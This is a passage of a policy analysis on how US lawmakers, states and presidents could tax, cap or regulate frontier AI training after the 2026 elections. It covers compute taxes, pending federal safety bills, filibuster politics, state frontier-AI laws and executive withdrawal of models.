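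The anti-coercion rule protects states, and companies have had less success invoking it, as the drug price cases showed. But developers could object to some conditions on free speech grounds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress may set terms for the work it funds, but it can't use the money to control a recipient's speech elsewhere. A requirement to test models that the government buys would probably survive that objection. A limit on what a developer's other models may tell private customers would be more vulnerable, though it is unclear how far courts will treat model output as the developer's speech.

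### Relocation and harm to useful AI

Critics of AI taxes mainly argue that companies would move. ITIF, a think tank that favors lighter regulation of technology, predicts in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that want data centers. Lautz and colleagues have the same worry about the Warner and Wyden plans, which don't cover investment outside the United States.

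A tax could push training runs to other countries. For people who fear catastrophe, this is a more serious objection than the usual one about lost jobs, because a dangerous training run is still dangerous abroad. Moving training abroad would also reduce the tax's revenue, which would weaken the case that the tax complies with the Byrd rule.

Supporters have partial answers to the objection that companies could avoid a tax by moving abroad. Wyden's staff say that foreign data centers need more thought, but they expect the American lead and barriers other than tax to keep some of the business at home. They would also tax services that data centers in space sell to US customers. The Sanders tax applies to companies, so moving a data center wouldn't avoid it. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, the bill would still treat the combined company as American in many cases, such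 as when the old shareholders kept more than half the stock, with an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new country. A tax on training could likewise apply to any model above a certain size sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, so a developer could avoid the tax only by giving up American customers.

On competition with China, Casar says the United States shouldn't join a "race to the bottom" that leaves workers in both countries worse off. His answer leaves open what would happen if China trained the models instead. A unilateral tax is easier to defend if the United States has a lead it can safely reduce, or if the tax comes with an international agreement.

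The second complaint is that a tax would hit useful AI. ITIF mentions drug development, epidemiology, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and expects smaller companies to suffer most. Lautz and colleagues add that a small tax on gross receipts can be a very large tax on profits. If a data center had $100 million in receipts and $90 million in costs, a 4% tax would take $4 million, or 40% of its profit. If its costs were $98 million, the tax would be twice its profit.

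Casar replies that slower adoption by big companies is "a feature as much as a bug", because it delays layoffs and gives workers time to adjust. Advocates who worry mainly about the most capable models have a better reply, since they could tax only very large training runs and not ordinary use. Most weather and fraud-detection systems would fall far below any threshold for such a tax. Developers would probably pass some of the tax on to customers, but the weather service wouldn't owe it for running its own models.

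Some critics of new taxes agree with part of Wyden's plan. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centers but would start by "nixing all the subsidies". Ending tax breaks may therefore be the easiest of these ideas to pass, but it would probably do the least to limit frontier AI.

### When a developer can afford the tax

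A tax works almost like a binding limit only if it exceeds what the developer expects to gain from the training run. This is hard to achieve with rich developers, who can pay early and wait years for a return. In the invented example, a 150% tax raises the cost of a run from $1 billion to $2.5 billion. That is less than 0.5% of what the largest data center companies plan to spend in 2026. A developer might pay much more if it thought the next model would give it a lasting lead over its rivals.

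The tax also stops the least valuable runs first, but the most valuable run may well be the one that produces the most capable and most dangerous model. In the example, the least promising runs end at low tax rates, while the most valuable one continues until the rate passes 250%. A cap would stop that run and allow the smaller ones. A tax could leave frontier training to the two or three richest companies, which might make them easier to supervise but would also concentrate power.

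Gordon and Patel note that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A developer that can produce the same model with half the computing power owes half the tax. To keep the tax from weakening over time, Congress could have the Treasury adjust it every year, as the Sanders bill does with its 10²⁵ threshold.

Drafters could try using two tax rates to raise steady revenue and nearly prohibit the largest training runs. They might tax all large training runs at 20% and charge 1,000% on computing power above a much higher threshold. But the Senate can remove a single phrase from a reconciliation bill, and the parliamentarian could advise against the top rate while accepting the rest. The 2022 drug tax also had extreme rates, but it protected federal savings, and this tax would have no such savings to protect.

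Waiving the tax for models that pass safety tests has a different weakness. Suppose the tax on a run is $500 million and the tests cost $50 million. A developer who expects to pass will take the tests, but one who expects to fail may pay the tax and release the model anyway, although that is the model the tests are supposed to catch. The tax would still lead to more testing than no tax, and a developer's decision to pay it would at least give the public a warning.

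The Sanders bill avoids this problem because a company couldn't pay to avoid having the government as an owner. With half the votes, the commission could probably block a training run that needed shareholders' or directors' approval. It could also appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties. But those powers, and an order that companies separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days, are the parts of the bill most likely to fail under the Byrd rule.

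Even if the powers survived, the commission would have trouble imposing a general pause. A pause works only if the leading developers stop at the same time, and the bill, as an ordinary antitrust precaution, forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete.

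## Routes outside the budget process

A tax can make frontier training more expensive, but a party that wants to forbid some training runs or stop the release of a dangerous model needs another route. It could pass an ordinary law, weaken the filibuster, work through state legislatures or rely on a president's existing powers, none of which are subject to the Byrd rule.

### Votes in the new Congress

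Democrats had won 260 House seats by December 4, 2026. Neither party has had so large a majority since Democrats won 267 seats in 1990 (Chantelle Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, Time). The last two races are Louisiana runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who sit with them.

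| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260–262 | None |
| End a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 of 173–175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

These figures assume that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes. In the House, Democrats can lose 42 of their 260 members and still pass a bill alone, but 44 House Democrats voted against the carbon cap in 2009. The margin is tighter in the Senate, where each Democrat who opposes an AI bill adds one to the number of Republican votes the bill needs.

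To override a veto, Democrats would need the votes of about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans. Congress overrode President Trump only once in his first term, on the annual defense bill, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. AI limits could be added to a bill like that, as the refrigerant cap was added to a spending bill, but leaders of both parties would have to agree to include them. An AI bill would also become law if Trump neither signed nor vetoed it within ten days, not counting Sundays, provided Congress was in session.

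### What the pending bills would require

Federal AI bills became stricter during 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan faced "significant pushback" over the idea. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies that invest heavily in AI research to be transparent and undergo independent assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

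House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Reps. Lieu and Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*).

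By December, three bills had become the main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Evaluation by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards |
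| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Evaluation by independent organizations, and government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Binding safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, one of the designs that would very probably fail under the Byrd rule. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) compares the situation with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

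The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what advocates of a cap or a pause want. Government evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release, which matters if a model's most dangerous use is helping to build the next one. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay civil penalties for violations. They would also be liable if their models harmed third parties through actions the developers didn't intend.

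Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, make a developer "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on the growth of its models' capabilities or on the inputs to development. Computing power is one of those inputs, so the center could in effect cap training runs. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would let it ban fully automated AI research.

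But the bill would permit the center to set such limits without requiring it to, so a center under an unsympathetic president could leave the power unused. Most of the bill would also take effect only 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in April 2027, the main duties would begin in October 2028, three months before the next president took office. The Commerce Secretary would, however, get the emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as limited to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

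All bills from the current Congress expire when it ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again.

### Whether a strong law could pass in 2027

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim argues that Democrats need only four Republican senators, that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after a heavy defeat, and that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly in the election while pro-safety groups did well.

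Finding four Republicans looks feasible. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI safety bill in September. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill that month to require an AI kill switch. Still, a senator who sponsors one AI bill may dislike another, and *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that none of the senators' bills had a date for a vote.

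Democrats may also have given up their best bargaining chip. Many Republicans and AI companies want federal law to replace state AI laws, and earlier negotiators offered this in exchange for federal safety rules. LawAI, a legal research organization, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such a trade before persuading Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that makes the same trade. It would give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also replace state AI laws.

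None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Leaving those laws in place probably makes the bills easier for Democrats to support and harder for Republicans. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan is still negotiating with him. Some Republicans do not want an override. Maloy praises the SAFE AI Act for letting Utah set its own safeguards.

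Hashim's forecast is weakest on whether the president would sign. Hashim suggests that Trump, who hates losing, might replace the close advisers who led the party to defeat. Hashim also expects AI companies to keep softening their opposition because they are preparing for a Democratic president. But new advisers might not favor AI limits either, and Hashim writes that "with Trump, nothing is certain".

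Trump's administration already controls frontier AI more tightly than its early statements suggested. In early December, a White House group called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Trump might therefore sign a law that made these arrangements permanent. But because he can already press companies informally, he has less reason to accept fixed procedures, particularly in a bill that would give Democrats a victory.

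Democratic leaders have other priorities too. Mesa describes Chuck Schumer's plan for the Senate's first 100 days, which names health care and tariffs but leaves the other issues open. In September, Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By December, only one of the three main proposals was bipartisan, and it came from the House. A law on testing, incident reports and emergency powers looks quite possible in 2027, but passing it in "the first few months" seems optimistic, and a mandatory cap or pause remains unlikely.

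### Ending or narrowing the filibuster

If Democrats can't win four Republican votes, they could change the Senate's 60-vote rule. A majority can do this by setting a new precedent, as Democrats did for most presidential nominees in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

Democrats last tried to change the filibuster rule in January 2022, after Republicans blocked a voting rights bill. Schumer proposed that, for that bill alone, opponents could delay a vote only for as long as they kept talking on the floor. The proposal failed 48 to 52 because Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema sided with the Republicans. The vote shows how hard it is to change the rule with a small majority, even for one bill that nearly the whole party considered essential.

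Trump then put the same pressure on Republicans. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, he told them to abolish the filibuster. Bloomberg Government's *Midterm Elections at Stake in Filibuster Fight, Trump Warns GOP* (2025) reports his warning that Democrats would be "far more likely to win the Midterms" if Republicans didn't. Wake Up To Politics' *Trump is Right* notes that he had also argued in his first term that Democrats would abolish it if Republicans did not. John Thune refused. Michigan Public reported that by April 2026 Trump wanted the change to pass his voting bill, the SAVE America Act, but Thune repeatedly said that Republicans didn't have the votes.

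In the new Senate, Democrats will need 51 votes to change the rule, because Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, would break a tie. They could therefore lose five of their 56 members. Manchin and Sinema have left, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, finds that the party is still divided:

- Schumer, who backed the 2022 change, has refused to commit himself since the election. Stella (2026), in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, quotes him promising to discuss it "at great length in our caucus".
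- Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who challenged Schumer for the leadership and lost by 38 to 12, calls the rule anti-democratic. But Van Hollen also told colleagues to try for four Republican votes first, so the result was not a direct vote on the filibuster.
- Andy Kim of New Jersey calls a change "a double-edged sword", while Ed Markey of Massachusetts is more open to one.
- Peggy Flanagan, newly elected in Minnesota, said as a candidate that she would support abolition under a Democratic majority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Retiring Senate Democrats open door to anti-filibuster successors*.

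Several other new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states, including Kansas and Texas. They have more to lose from a change that their voters might see as a partisan power grab.

Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, argues that a Democratic Senate and a Republican president make this the right moment. A change now would look less self-serving because Democrats couldn't immediately use it to pass whatever they liked, but that also gives them little reason to act. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) describes five possible reforms and warns that Trump's veto could make even the most sweeping one ineffective until 2029.

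For AI, ending the filibuster before then would help only if Trump were willing to sign a bill that fewer than four Republican senators would support. That would be unusual, because Republican senators rarely refuse to back something Trump wants to sign.

A smaller reform proposed by the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the retiring Republican Steve Daines might matter more. Their package would keep the 60-vote threshold but, as Mesa describes it, let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. Depending on how the rule defines "bipartisan", a version of the SAFE AI Act with a few Republican supporters could qualify. However, the package needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want the Senate to vote before Daines leaves in January.

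Democrats could gain unified control no earlier than January 20, 2029, when the next president takes office. They would have to win the presidency and keep the House, but they could lose up to six Senate seats and still control the chamber if their vice president broke ties. They could then abolish the filibuster and pass a training cap with no Republican votes. A later Republican majority could repeal the cap just as easily, because repeal would no longer need 60 Senate votes.

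### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Democrats already have unified control of several large states, whose legislatures pass most bills by simple majority. Three of these states have passed laws that bind frontier AI developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
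| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the only state that requires yearly outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

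The three states have imposed duties that a developer can't avoid by declining a subsidy, which Congress probably couldn't do through reconciliation. But none of the laws caps training or requires a licence. They mostly make a company describe its precautions, follow them and report when something goes wrong.

Some of the votes were more partisan than others. California's Senate gave SB 53 final approval in September 2025 by 29 to 8, close to a party-line vote in a chamber of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. New York's Senate passed the original RAISE Act by 58 to 1 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 seats there, so at least 17 Republicans voted yes. In Illinois, Democrats had large enough majorities in both chambers to pass SB 315 without Republican votes.

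Democratic governors have been a bigger obstacle than Republican legislators. In both California and New York, Democrats had enough votes in the legislature to pass a stricter law, but the governor stopped or weakened it. In 2024 Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to keep a way to shut the models down and exposed the developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A milder bill, SB 53, replaced it. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million.

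The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that a draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could override all three state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and treats the draft's frontier rules as the most important part for many developers. Trump also signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

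The risk that Congress will override state AI laws has fallen since the summer. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards (ARI 2026), and none of the three main bills would do so. Democrats also have majorities in both houses, so they can keep a simple override from reaching the president. They might still accept an override in exchange for a federal safety law, and some would not mind. In Obernolte's announcement of the original FRONTIER Act, the California Democrat Scott Peters praised "clear, uniform" standards over rules that differ from state to state.

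A state could try something stronger, such as a ban on selling models trained above a certain size. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would give the ban some legal support. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers raised them. But a developer could still use a banned model internally in another state, where it might do research or run the company's own systems.

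### What a president can do alone

The fastest way to bind developers is an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. In October 2023, President Biden used one to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national security, and require companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. The order did not limit what anyone could train. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

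The Trump administration later went much further. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign buyers. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an order making federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

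A Republican administration took frontier models off the market, while the Democratic one had only asked for reports. This counts against the idea that AI limits depend on Democrats. The government acted within days and didn't need to persuade any senators.

The administration also didn't have to explain itself much. LawAI objects that it relied on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process, and wants Congress to fix this with legislation. If the rules are vague, a government that can withdraw a model for safety reasons can also withdraw one to punish a company it dislikes, or leave a model alone because it favors the company.

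A Democratic president could use the same powers from January 2029. A lasting cap on training would require a broader reading of them than a 19-day withdrawal did. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance, and a cap on the AI industry would surely be one. Courts often defer to presidents on national security, which might help the cap survive a legal challenge, but the next president could still end it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order.

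### Whether either party is united enough

The NOTUS survey described earlier gives a rough idea of how many votes each party could deliver. Fewer than 15% of Democrats in Congress seemed generally positive about AI, and fewer than 15% of Republicans seemed generally critical. If those shares hold in the new Senate, at most eight of the 56 Democrats would be positive about AI, and at most six of the 44 Republicans would be critical of it.

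If every Democrat supported an AI bill, six Republicans would be enough to end a filibuster but not to override a veto. If the eight positive Democrats voted no, the bill would have

56 − 8 + 6 = 54 votes,

which is six short of 60. These numbers are only illustrative, because the survey covered a different Congress and a general attitude to AI doesn't decide a vote. A senator may like AI and want safety tests, or dislike data centers and have no view on training runs. They do show that a supporter of AI limits has to care about unity among Democrats as well as the number of Republicans.

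Democrats disagree about how far to go. Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with them, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. California's Democrats are especially divided, since many AI companies are based there. Nancy Pelosi and several of the state's other House Democrats opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Schiff and Jacobs now sponsor two of the strictest federal bills.

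Republicans are divided too, which makes a bipartisan law easier to imagine but makes it very hard to pass a limit with Republican votes alone. In a Transformer series on the 2028 election, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, argues that the party should offer safeguards that still let the country move fast.

In the states that Jacobson and colleagues studied, early agreement between the parties weakened as proposals became stricter. The same could happen in Congress in 2027. Many members of both parties may vote for incident reports and outside tests, but split over a bill that would stop a company from training its next model.
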